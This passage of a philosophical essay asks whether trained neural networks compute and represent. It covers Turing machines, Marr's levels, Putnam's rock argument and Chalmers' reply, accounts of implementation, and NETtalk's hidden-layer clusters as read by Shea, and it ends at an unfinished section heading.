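# Do deep networks compute and represent? What groups of nodes do, and what remains unanswered

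## The theory that thinking is computation over representations, and what a trained network is

The computational-representational theory of cognition holds that thinking consists of algorithms operating on representations, which are internal states that stand for things. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as long division. On this view, a person working out the way home passes through a series of inner states that carry information about streets and turnings, and definite rules lead from each state to the next. The theory grew out of logic and computer science and became the standard view in cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* still describes the claim that the mind computes as the field's main working hypothesis, and most defenders of that claim also hold that the mind computes over representations.

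Deep neural networks are computing systems that learn from examples to classify images, play Go and produce text. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number inside it, but researchers still disagree about which algorithm it carries out, which parts perform which steps, and what, if anything, its internal states represent. The disagreement bears on the standard theory that thinking is computation over representations, because networks now do many of the things the theory set out to explain, and they learned to do so without anyone writing symbols or rules into them.

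### Symbols, rules and content

The mathematician Alan Turing supplied the theory's model of computation in 1936. A Turing machine works on a tape of cells, each of which holds one symbol or nothing. A scanner reads one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. Based on the current state and the symbol under the scanner, a finite table determines whether the machine writes, erases, or moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Turing had in mind a person calculating with pencil and paper, and he argued that a Turing machine can reproduce any symbolic procedure a person could follow.

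A very short table is enough for addition. The tape starts with three strokes, a blank cell, and two more strokes, and the scanner starts at the left end. In state A, the scanner moves right over strokes until it reaches the blank, where it writes a stroke and the machine enters state B. In state B, the scanner moves right over strokes until it reaches the next blank, then steps back one cell and the machine enters state C. In state C, the scanner erases the stroke under it and the machine stops, leaving five strokes on the tape. The table has rules only for strokes and blanks, but if a row of strokes stands for a number, the machine has added three and two.

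Newell and Simon (1975), who helped found artificial intelligence as a field, turned this picture into a claim about intelligence in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy structures of symbols, called expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression stays the same until a process changes or deletes it. They hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, and presented this as an empirical claim that might turn out false. Because the hypothesis includes the word "necessary", it predicts that any system that shows general intelligence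 should prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. This prediction also covers neural networks, but testing it on them requires that someone can carry out the analysis.

In a 1980 essay reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor separated the theory into a representational part and a computational part. According to the representational part, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation whose content is that Marvin is melancholy. Thinking that Sam is melancholy requires a representation with a different content, and hoping that Marvin is melancholy requires a different relation to the same representation. The computational part adds the stronger claim that mental processes operate on representations by their form, roughly their shape, and have no access to what the representations refer to or whether they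 are true. Fodor illustrated this with Terry Winograd's program for moving and discussing toy blocks. The blocks did not exist, but the program ran just as it would have if they had, because the programmer had arranged the machine's memory as if they were there.

If the rules don't depend on what the symbols mean, the theory must explain why thinking makes sense at all. Its answer comes from formal logic. A rule for deriving "P" from any expression of the form "P and Q" refers only to the expression's shape, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. With well-chosen rules of this kind, symbols are processed in ways that fit their meanings, and engineers know how to build machines that follow such rules. Fodor counted this among the best reasons to believe the theory, since it explains how a physical mechanism could reason.

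The theory also sets a standard for explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete computational model of a mental process describes the representations involved, isolates the elementary operations on them, and gives the mechanical rules for applying those operations. In the classical version, the representations are stored in memory locations, so one could look for each intermediate result in a particular place. The rules need not be stored this way. Daniel Dennett once reported a designer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although the program contained no such statement. Fodor replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, that a system must explicitly represent whatever its processes consult, such as the position on the board, but a rule can be implicit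 in how the system runs.

The vehicle of a representation is the internal state or structure that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. The numerals 37, 100101 (in binary) and XXXVII are three vehicles with the same content. The marks "11" mean eleven in decimal and three in binary, so inspecting a vehicle alone does not reveal its content. The content of a representation determines when it is correct. A belief that Emmanuel Macron is French is true or false depending on his nationality, and a visual experience of a red sphere is inaccurate if no red sphere is there. A thermal expansion crack in a pavement has causes but does not represent them, so it cannot be correct or incorrect.

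### Marr's three levels

In a book on vision whose framework spread through cognitive science, Marr (1982) argued that understanding what a machine computes requires understanding it at three levels. He explained the levels with a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers how the device does this, which includes how it represents the inputs and outputs and what algorithm it uses to turn one into the other. Most registers use ordinary digits and the school method of adding the rightmost column first and carrying. The bottom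 level is the hardware, such as gears or transistors. Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, and two enthusiasts used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

Most of the trouble over neural networks starts with the gap between the top level and the middle one. The top level specifies a mathematical function, a pairing of inputs with outputs, such as 27 and 15 with 42. Several algorithms compute that function. One register might add column by column, working out 7 + 5 = 12, writing 2, carrying 1, and then working out 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Another might start at 27 and count up fifteen times. A third might look up the answer in a stored table of sums. If all three are always right, we can't tell them apart by their answers, however many sums we check.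 Timing may offer a hint, since counting takes longer for larger numbers.

The two registers differ in their intermediate results. In the register that carries, some part holds the 1 carried from the first column to the second. Forcing that part to 0 makes the display show 32. The counting register has no part that holds a carry, so the same intervention is impossible.

The choice of representation also affects which facts are easy to use. The decimal numeral 64 and the binary numeral 1000000 specify the same number completely, but only the binary one shows at a glance that the number is a power of two. As Marr put it, a representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover.

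### What a trained network is

A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. The units are called nodes, or neurons, after the brain cells that inspired them. Input nodes receive numbers that encode the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and output nodes deliver the result. Hidden nodes lie between them, and a network with several layers of hidden nodes is called a deep network. In the simplest arrangement, every node sends its output to every node in the next layer. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one node influences the other.

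Each node does a small sum. It multiplies every incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice of function leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a node with three inputs the whole calculation is

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b),

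where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. Take inputs of 3, 1 and 2, weights of 0.5, −2 and 1, and a bias of −0.5. The products are 1.5, −2 and 2, the total with the bias is 1, and so the node outputs 1. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −1 and the node outputs 0. This output is the node's activation for the given input.

The activations of a group of nodes form a list of numbers, and it is often convenient to treat the list as a point in space. With two nodes the point lies on a plane, and with a thousand it lies in a space of a thousand dimensions. Researchers call this activation space, and in much of the work on what networks represent, they look for patterns there rather than in single nodes.

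Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers, runs an example through the network, compares the output with the known answer, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the node above should have output 2 instead of 1 for the inputs 3, 1 and 2. A standard rule changes each weight by the shortfall (1) times that weight's input times a small constant, say 0.05. The weights become 0.65, −1.95 and 1.1, the bias becomes −0.45, and the output for the same inputs rises to 1.75.

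Hidden nodes are harder to train because the examples contain no desired output for them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation, the method that became standard. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, training even the modest networks of earlier decades typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment. If training goes well, the network also gives good answers for inputs that were not among the examples.

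### What the weights leave open

When a machine runs a written program, it seems easy to tell which algorithm it is running. A cash register's software, for example, might add numbers using a loop over columns and a variable named "carry". Someone reading the code can see the method, and an engineer can find the memory location that holds the carry while the program runs. Newell and Simon relied on this when they called programs designed artefacts and remarked that "we can open them up and look inside".

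A network that has learned to add also runs on written code, but that code contains only instructions to multiply, add and apply the simple function, layer after layer. With different weights, the same code will run a network of the same shape that sorts photographs. Whatever is specific to addition lies in the weights, which were adjusted during training for their effect on the output. The training examples gave the correct sums but no method for working them out.

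Everyone agrees on the arithmetic a trained network performs, but Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, regard calling that arithmetic the algorithm as a trivial use of Marr's levels. Doing so labels the lists of activations "representations" and the entire pass from input to output "the algorithm", but does not explain how the network does its task. They are more hopeful about mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and they divide its work into searching for what networks represent and for the operations that networks perform on those representations.

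Other sciences accept higher-level descriptions. Marr's example was a bottle of gas, which can be described by its temperature and pressure or by the motion of its many particles, and physicists can show that the two descriptions are consistent. The arithmetic of a network also does not rule out symbols at a higher level. A digital computer is a network of logic gates, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed such gates in 1943 as idealised neurons. Researchers were already debating in the 1980s whether neural networks replace symbolic processing or merely implement it in another medium. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of cognitive science in the age of deep learning*, points out that the answer for today's networks still depends on controversial assumptions about what counts as implementation. Physicists agree on how a gas's temperature relates to the motion of its particles, but how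 a network's arithmetic relates to algorithms is part of the dispute.

Claims about representation face a similar problem. In their 1986 abstract, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". The designer of a network decides what an input node's activation stands for, such as the brightness of a particular pixel. In some simple early models the designer assigned a meaning to every node, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that such nodes represent only by fiat. Hidden nodes in a trained network have no assigned meaning, so a claim about what they represent needs other support.

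### Four questions about any trained network

A network that adds could be using any of several algorithms. The candidates include carrying, counting, looking up memorised cases, and methods not taught in school. Each would produce correct sums on the inputs someone has tried, so correct sums show that the network computes the right function on those inputs, but not which algorithm it uses.

If the network carries a 1, something in it should serve the same function as the 1 stored in the register. This might be a single node, or a pattern across hundreds of nodes that also take part in other steps. Which parts of the network perform which step may depend on whether one divides it into nodes, groups of nodes, whole layers or directions in activation space.

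One of those nodes might become active exactly when the right-hand digits add up to ten or more. Its activation would then provide information about whether there is a carry. Saying that the activation is a vehicle with the carry as its content is a further claim, which implies that the activation would be an error if it occurred during the sum 21 + 14, where there is no carry. Philosophers disagree about what would justify that claim, and about whether the rest of the network has to use the information.

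There may not be one correct description of what a network computes. Two descriptions might fit the same weights equally well, even though only one includes a carry. Further experiments might decide between them, or both might be true at different levels of detail. Triviality arguments, such as Hilary Putnam's about a rock, raise the more radical possibility that almost any physical system carries out almost every computation, if "carrying out a computation" is defined loosely enough.

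## Putnam's rock and the question of when a system carries out a computation

Philosophers say that a physical object implements an abstract procedure if it carries the procedure out, as a cash register does with the school method of addition. The simplest theory of implementation, the simple mapping account, requires only that each physical state of a system be paired with a state of the computation in a way that preserves the computation's transitions. Whenever the computation's rules lead from state A to state B, a physical state paired with A must be followed by one paired with B. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that the account is attractive because it needs only the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map and suits many kinds of computational model. However, the account seems to imply that any physical system implements any computation.

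### A rock that runs any automaton

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are computational states, defined by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another. He later rejected this idea and tried to prove it empty in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His proof concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. The simplest kind has no inputs or outputs.

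Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock lies on a table from 12:00 to 12:04. Putnam argued that the rock's total physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it. We can call its conditions during the four minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4, and define a physical state a as "s1 or s3" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4". The rock then passes through a, b, a, b. If we pair a with A and b with B, the rock has run the automaton through A, B, A, B.

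The same four minutes can also be matched to other automata. For a traffic light that goes red, green, amber, red, the grouping changes so that s1 and s4 count as red, s2 as green and s3 as amber. With more and shorter time slices, the method covers any automaton of this kind, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system implements all of them. Choosing the grouping requires already knowing the automaton's sequence of states, and the rock supplies only a series of distinct conditions to match to that sequence.

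John Searle made a similar claim with less argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would run any program. He concluded that observers assign computation to physical systems, and that it is not a feature of the physical world. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) recounts how the philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied the missing proof, using a construction in which a memory register can sit in different parts of the wall at different times. Copeland took this as a reason to set stricter conditions on implementation, including that the labelling not be made up after the event.

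If the arguments worked, and if running the right computation were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds. The arguments would also cause problems for computer science. As Shagrir points out, computer scientists look for faster algorithms, but a rock would already be running the fast and slow ones at the same time.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock can't take in the right inputs or produce the right outputs. He argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. For example, one machine might answer 0 to every number, while another tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. On Putnam's argument, anything that implements the first also implements the second. Even this weaker claim would make it pointless to ask how a neural network adds, because any network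 that adds correctly would be carrying, counting and looking up sums all at once.

### Transitions that did not happen

The most influential reply was Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He argued that a computation's rules specify what would happen in other circumstances as well as the states a system actually passes through, and that a system implements the computation only if its causal structure guarantees that it would follow the rules in those circumstances too.

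Putnam's rock fails this requirement even for the transitions that occurred. It went from a to b under the exact conditions of those four minutes, but a passing lorry might have shaken it into a physical state in neither group. It also fails for transitions that did not occur. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, and a rule that C leads to D. Putnam matched the rock to only one run of the automaton, which did not include C. No physical state of the rock therefore corresponds to C, and nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone from C to D.

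Chalmers then showed that a small change makes Putnam's result hold for automata without inputs. The rock needs a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states stand for A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, they stand for C, D and whatever follows. Even if the dial was never at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D if it had been, so all the conditionals hold. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe anything interesting, since their states follow one another in a single sequence.

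Adding inputs, which let a machine's states branch, does not solve the problem either. A system that keeps a record of every input is in a different state after every possible history, so one can pair each of its states with the state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Peter Godfrey-Smith built a similar case in 2009, and Schiller works through it in detail in *The Swapping Constraint*. A vending machine sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins, so it needs three states: empty, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. A bucket of water then replaces the machine's insides. Each coin dropped in leaves the water in a new condition and sends out ripples that disturb the air above in a unique way. An output device sorts these disturbances and releases a Coke after those that follow a 5-cent and then a 10-cent coin. The bucket now matches the vending machine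 for every sequence of coins within the period considered, including sequences nobody tried.

Some philosophers object to relying on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking a connection in an idle part of a system changes what the system would have done, but hardly seems able to change what it is experiencing. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* also disputes Chalmers's use of counterfactuals. The objection is weaker against an account of computation than against a theory of consciousness, because a calculator with a severed wire may still get 2 + 2 right while no longer implementing addition.

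### States with parts

Clocks, dials and buckets can all count as implementing the automaton because its state is a single unit with no internal structure, so any distinct condition of the physical system can stand in for it. Chalmers therefore proposed the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components. Rules determine the next value of each component from the current values of the components and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require.

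Two lamps are enough to show the difference. At each tick, the left lamp copies the right lamp's previous state, and the right lamp flips if the left lamp was on. If the left lamp starts off and the right lamp starts on, the pair (left/right) goes from off/on to on/on, then to on/off, and back to off/on. An ordinary finite-state automaton could represent these three configurations as states P, Q and R, and any rock with a clock could go through those states.

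To implement the version with components, the rock needs one part for each lamp. Its left half can stand for the left lamp and its right half for the right lamp. Over four minutes the left half passes through states l1 to l4, which we label off, on, on, off. The right half passes through r1 to r4, which we label on, on, off, on. With these labels, the run matches the lamps' sequence. But the four states of each half can combine in sixteen ways, and only four of those combinations occurred in the run. The combination of l3 with r1, for instance, counts as on/on, so it would have to lead to a state that counts as on/off. The rock's history gives no reason to expect that it would.

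A trivial implementation is still possible if every part stores the previous state of every other part. Chalmers calculated that, with three parts, each would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, but he conceded that such a system should not count as an implementation even if it could exist.

The account requires a distinct physical region for each component, which seems too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same item from place to place. But if we drop the requirement altogether, the components lose their independence and the old problem returns. Several critics, including Matthias Scheutz and Mark Sprevak, have argued that the account also needs a limit on which physical states we may group together. Shagrir thinks the revised account handles rocks and walls well enough, because the original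 proofs no longer work and he knew of no new ones for these objects.

Chalmers accepted that some unwanted descriptions would remain. A rock still implements an automaton with one state that always leads to itself, and a laptop may implement many programs at once. He considered this harmless because only a small fraction of physical systems implement any given complex automaton. This seems right as an answer to Putnam, but it leaves open which of the computations a system implements, if any, explains what the system does.

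### Functions, meanings and natural groupings

Stomachs and hurricanes also have causal structures, and with enough ingenuity one can describe them as implementing some automaton. Shagrir accepts that implementation is necessary for computing but denies that it is sufficient, because a hurricane computes nothing even under such a description. If he is right, an account of computing needs a further condition.

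Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account requires a computing system to have a function, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its internal states according to a rule that depends on differences between those states and not on what they are made of. Rocks have no such function, so they don't compute on this account. Stomachs have a function, but it depends on particular chemicals, whereas one can build an adding machine from gears or transistors.

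The obvious difficulty is explaining where functions come from. If a calculator gets its function from its designers, then an exact copy that formed by accident would have no function, even though it would display the right sums. Defenders can accept this consequence, or they can tie functions to what a part now contributes to a larger system's goals. The accidental calculator would then acquire a function when someone began to use it. Shagrir doubts that function is what is missing, and looks to representation instead.

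Semantic accounts hold that a system computes partly because its states represent things. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". In Shagrir's version, a computing system implements some formal structure, some of its physical quantities represent things in a target domain, and relations within the system mirror relations in that domain. Sprevak has also defended a semantic approach. Michael Rescorla ties many of the computations that matter in cognitive science to representation, but in *Computational Implementation* (2016) he treats implementation as a basic concept, like cause or person, which philosophers can clarify without defining it or reducing it to anything else. On either view, the rock does not count as computing unless someone can show that its states represent something.

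The semantic account looks circular to the many philosophers who hoped to explain representation through computation. If a system's states have content because it carries out the right computation, that content can't also determine which computation it carries out. Chalmers therefore insists that we specify computations by their form alone. Shagrir replies that there is little evidence that computation ever explained content. A naturalistic theory could also explain content by other means, such as the causal links between a state and what it represents, and then use content to explain computation. This reply avoids the circle, but it makes every claim about computation depend on a theory of content, and philosophers agree even less about content than about computation.

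Godfrey-Smith proposes a more modest remedy, which is to require that the physical states we count as the same computational state be physically similar. A real vending machine meets this requirement because a switch sits in roughly the same position whenever the machine holds 5 cents. The bucket does not, because the conditions that count as "holding 5 cents" have nothing relevant in common except the coins that preceded them.

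Chalmers doubted that any objective line between natural and unnatural groupings could settle the question. Requiring grouped states to be similar still allows very different machines to run the same program, because the requirement compares states only within one system. We can sensibly group the states of a mechanical vending machine, and separately those of an electronic one. It is harder to say how similar the states must be, since no two match down to the last molecule. Schiller suggests that two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without disturbing the system's organisation. Swapping two "5 cents" states in a vending machine changes nothing important, but swapping two states grouped together in the bucket produces different ripples, and someone would have to rebuild the device that sorts them.

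### A gate that is both AND and OR

Even when an electronic device works reliably, its behavior may not settle what it computes. For example, a gate might have two input wires and one output wire, each carrying a low or a high voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high. What the gate computes depends on whether the high or the low voltage stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
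|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high voltage counts as 0, the gate computes OR, because the output is 1 if at least one input is 1. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. Unlike the rock, the gate satisfies Chalmers's conditions under both descriptions, because its transitions are reliable, they hold for inputs nobody has tried, and each component of its state has its own wire.

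A device with three voltage bands, low, middle and high, makes it harder to maintain that AND and OR are just two notations for a single operation on voltages. Suppose two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other combination gives a middle one. The device computes AND if we count only high as 1, and OR if we count both middle and high as 1. These descriptions differ in which physical differences they treat as important. Requiring that only similar voltages be grouped together doesn't settle which description is right, because the middle band resembles both of its neighbours.

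Shagrir's main argument for the semantic view is that one system can implement several automata at once, and what its states represent settles which computation we should attribute to it. Piccinini, Joe Dewhurst and others have disputed this. For example, a mechanist can look at the surrounding machinery and say that the device computes AND if the next component responds only to high voltages. That settles the grouping in this case without mentioning content. It doesn't settle which voltage to call 1 in the simpler gate, but a mechanist may reasonably say that there is no further fact to determine.

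### What each account would ask of a trained network

Some earlier accounts required computers to work with discrete symbols, which would have excluded many networks. According to Shagrir, Piccinini once denied that networks with continuous values compute, but later seems to have changed his mind. Shagrir's counterexample is a network that John Hopfield and David Tank described in 1985 for finding short routes between cities. Its activations vary continuously, but researchers regard it as computing no less than a network whose nodes are either on or off.

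Suppose a network has learned to add, and someone claims that it carries digits, as in the method taught in school. On the simple mapping account, this claim is true as long as we can match the network's activations to the steps of that method. We always can if we are free to group the activations however we like.

On the causal account, the test is the same as for the cash register. If we set the part that supposedly holds the carry to 0, the answer should come out as if nothing had been carried. The match must also hold for other sums and other settings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop Chalmers's idea in this direction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They say that a network implements an algorithm when interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have matching effects, a relation called causal abstraction. They compare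 two mathematical descriptions, the network's arithmetic and the algorithm, so they can set aside the chips on which the network runs.

Chalmers's demand for separate parts fits trained networks poorly, since one group of nodes often takes part in several steps. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an alignment map, a function that re-describes the activations before we look for the algorithm's variables in them. The central difficulty now is how much freedom to allow the map, because Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under modest assumptions and with no limit on the map, every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. Godfrey-Smith's restriction would require the activations that count as "carry 1" to form a recognisable group, such as all those beyond a certain threshold in one direction, rather than a list compiled by working out each sum first.

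On the mechanistic account, the part must also have the function of carrying. Training alone doesn't establish that it does, because training rewards correct answers reached by any method. A mechanist would still have to show what the part contributes to those answers.

On the semantic account, whether the part computes a carry depends on whether its activity represents one. If the part becomes active when nothing needs carrying, a defender of the account needs grounds for saying that the network made an error rather than that the researcher mislabeled the part.

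## NETtalk and what counts as a representation among hidden nodes

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a small neural network that learned to read English text aloud. Philosophers often used it as an example when arguing about what hidden nodes do. Its designers chose what the input and output nodes stood for, but training determined what the hidden nodes responded to. The trained network pronounced most of the sounds in unfamiliar words correctly, so its hidden nodes seemed a good place to look for representations that nobody had designed.

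### A network that reads aloud

English spelling is irregular. The letter "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial speech systems of the time stored the pronunciations of common and irregular words in a table and applied written rules to the rest. NETtalk had neither a table nor written rules.

The network took in seven characters at a time and had to produce the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle one. When the seven characters were "a cat" with a space on either side, the middle one was "c" and the correct output was /k/. The text then moved along by one character. Each of the seven positions had 29 input nodes, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden nodes, which fed 26 output nodes. The network had 18,629 adjustable weights.

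Twenty-one of the output nodes stood mostly for features of speech sounds, such as voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate), and five marked stress and syllable boundaries. The code for /b/ consisted of the features voiced, labial (made with the lips) and stop (made by blocking the air). The code for /p/ was the same without voicing. The researchers took the network's answer to be the phoneme whose code best matched the output pattern.

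NETtalk first learned by backpropagation from 1,024 words of a child's transcribed speech. Early on it produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. After 50 passes through the text it got 95% of the phonemes right, and 78% on the next 439 words from the same child. A version with 120 hidden nodes, trained on 1,000 common words, reached 98% on those words and 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words before any training on the dictionary. A version with no hidden nodes got 82% on the common words, so a good deal of the task doesn't need them.

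Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the standard network's weights held about 80,000 bits of information, against nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary, so the network had no room to memorise the dictionary. At the same rate, a thousand words would take only about 100,000 bits, not much more than the weights held. The scores on new words are therefore better evidence than this estimate that the network had picked up regularities.

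### Grouping the hidden activity

About a fifth of the hidden nodes were highly active for any given input. One responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities, so the researchers looked for structure in the activation patterns across all 80 nodes. They listed 79 letter-to-sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced /k/ and "c" pronounced /s/. For each pair, they averaged each hidden node's activation over the training words in which the pair occurred. The 80 averages for a pair defined a point in an 80-dimensional activation space, and the researchers used hierarchical cluster analysis to group the points by distance.

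In a simple example with two hidden nodes, the averages are (0.9, 0.2) for "p", (0.8, 0.2) for "b", (0.1, 0.7) for "a" and (0.2, 0.9) for "e". The procedure first joins "p" and "b", which are 0.1 apart, and then "a" and "e", which are about 0.22 apart. It joins the two pairs last, at about 0.99, the distance between their furthest members. The tree's main fork therefore separates consonants from vowels. The procedure will build a tree from any points, even random ones, so a tree is interesting only if its branches correspond to something, as the main fork does here.

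The main fork in NETtalk's tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within the vowels, letter-sound pairs with the same letter lay together. The consonants grouped more by sound, so /p/ lay near /b/. The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details.

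Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, used NETtalk to argue that a system can do a complex task without symbols or rules for manipulating them. They contrasted this position with the view that thinking is like drawing logical conclusions from sentences in the head. NETtalk's learning procedure contained no pronunciation rules, but a higher-level description of the trained network might still include symbols, as a higher-level description of a computer's logic gates does.

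### Nodes, groups, regions and weights

If something in NETtalk represents vowels, the simplest candidate for the vehicle is a single node. The designers used single nodes this way in the output layer, where one node stands for voicing, and the hidden node that responded only to vowels seems to work the same way. Shea (2003), in his doctoral thesis *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, uses the term "microfeatural assumption" for the extension of this idea to every hidden node. On this assumption, each node stands for some property, often a complicated one, and a pattern of activity stands for a combination of these properties.

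Shea objects that the assumption leads to long, disjunctive contents, such as "a soft c, or an e at the end of a word, or the first sound of 'these'". Adding or removing one node would also change the content of every pattern. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find nodes that had the same function in different networks, so contents assigned node by node would not explain why all the networks succeed.

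A node's responses can also be a poor guide to its function. Churchland and Sejnowski describe another network, built by Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski, that computed the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. Its hidden nodes responded to bars and edges, much like cells in the visual cortex that many neuroscientists thought detected the boundaries of objects. But in the network, these responses helped compute curvature. Churchland and Sejnowski concluded that nobody can tell a node's function from its inputs without also examining where its output goes.

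Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) and Churchland preferred to count groups of hidden nodes as representations. For a typical letter-to-sound pair, about 15 of the 80 hidden nodes were very active, and the groups for different pairs overlapped. Spreading activity across nodes in this way would help explain why NETtalk tolerated damage. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight made little difference, although the average size of a weight was only 0.8. However, a list of active nodes omits how active each one is, and two sounds could activate the same nodes at different levels.

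A point in activation space specifies the activation level of every hidden node. It is a complete description of the hidden layer at that moment, and it determines everything the output layer receives. But points are too specific to serve as representational vehicles. The "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "cap" produce slightly different points, and treating these as different vehicles would hide what the two cases have in common. A region of activation space can include both points.

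The weights may have a different kind of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, hold that information is stored in the weights. NETtalk's weights preserve what it has learned about English even when there is no text in the window. But they are the same whether the middle letter is a vowel or a consonant, so they can't represent that it is a vowel. They are better suited to lasting knowledge, including the kind of rule that Fodor thought could be implicit in how a system runs.

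### Shea's argument for clusters

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urges philosophers to be explicit about which entities in a network are supposed to have content. He proposes that these entities, the vehicles of content, are clusters in activation space, an idea worked out at length in the thesis. He argues that a network's success on new inputs is left unexplained by the sceptical view that it simply fits its training examples and that nothing inside it needs interpreting.

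A new input may produce a pattern of hidden activity that the network has never produced before. If the pattern falls into the same cluster as those of some training examples, we can say that the network is treating the new input as it treated those examples. This could lead to a right answer by luck. But if it regularly leads to right answers, the likely explanation is that the new input shares a task-relevant property with those examples, and that this property is why its pattern fell into that cluster. Shea argues that to explain the network's success this way is already to treat the cluster as representing the property.

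Shea takes a cluster's content to be the property that its training examples share, that distinguishes them from examples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the output. A network can therefore misrepresent its input. If the "y" in "yes" landed in a cluster whose training examples were all vowels, the network would be misrepresenting a consonant as a vowel, and would probably mispronounce it. Shea also mentions an unpublished story about a network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks but failed on a new batch, because all the original tank pictures had been taken in the morning and the network, on his account, had been tracking the light.

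According to the argument, clusters help explain the network's behavior, which a mere correlation between hidden activity and vowels would not do. The argument depends on new inputs falling into the old clusters. The 1987 analysis of NETtalk doesn't show that they do, because its averages came from training words, but Shea cites other networks in which researchers did observe this. One could test NETtalk by checking whether letters it pronounces correctly in new words fall into the appropriate clusters and letters it mispronounces tend to fall elsewhere.

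Another difficulty is that a gap between clusters is not enough to show that the network uses the difference, because distant points can have the same effect on the next layer. If a node in that layer gives the first of two hidden nodes a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 2, it receives the same total from (0.1, 0.5) as from (0.9, 0.5). An analyst could find two well-separated clusters there, although the node does not distinguish between them. Shea says that nearby points send similar signals to the next layer whatever the weights are, which is roughly true if the weights are not very large, but also accepts that later layers can bring distant points together.

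The space can also be divided into polytopes, which are flat-sided regions. Their boundaries can follow the places where the next layer's response changes, whereas clusters follow the spacing of the examples. Townsend's (2023) master's thesis compares clusters with polytopes and with an approach that bases content on structural resemblance.

### Below the level of symbols

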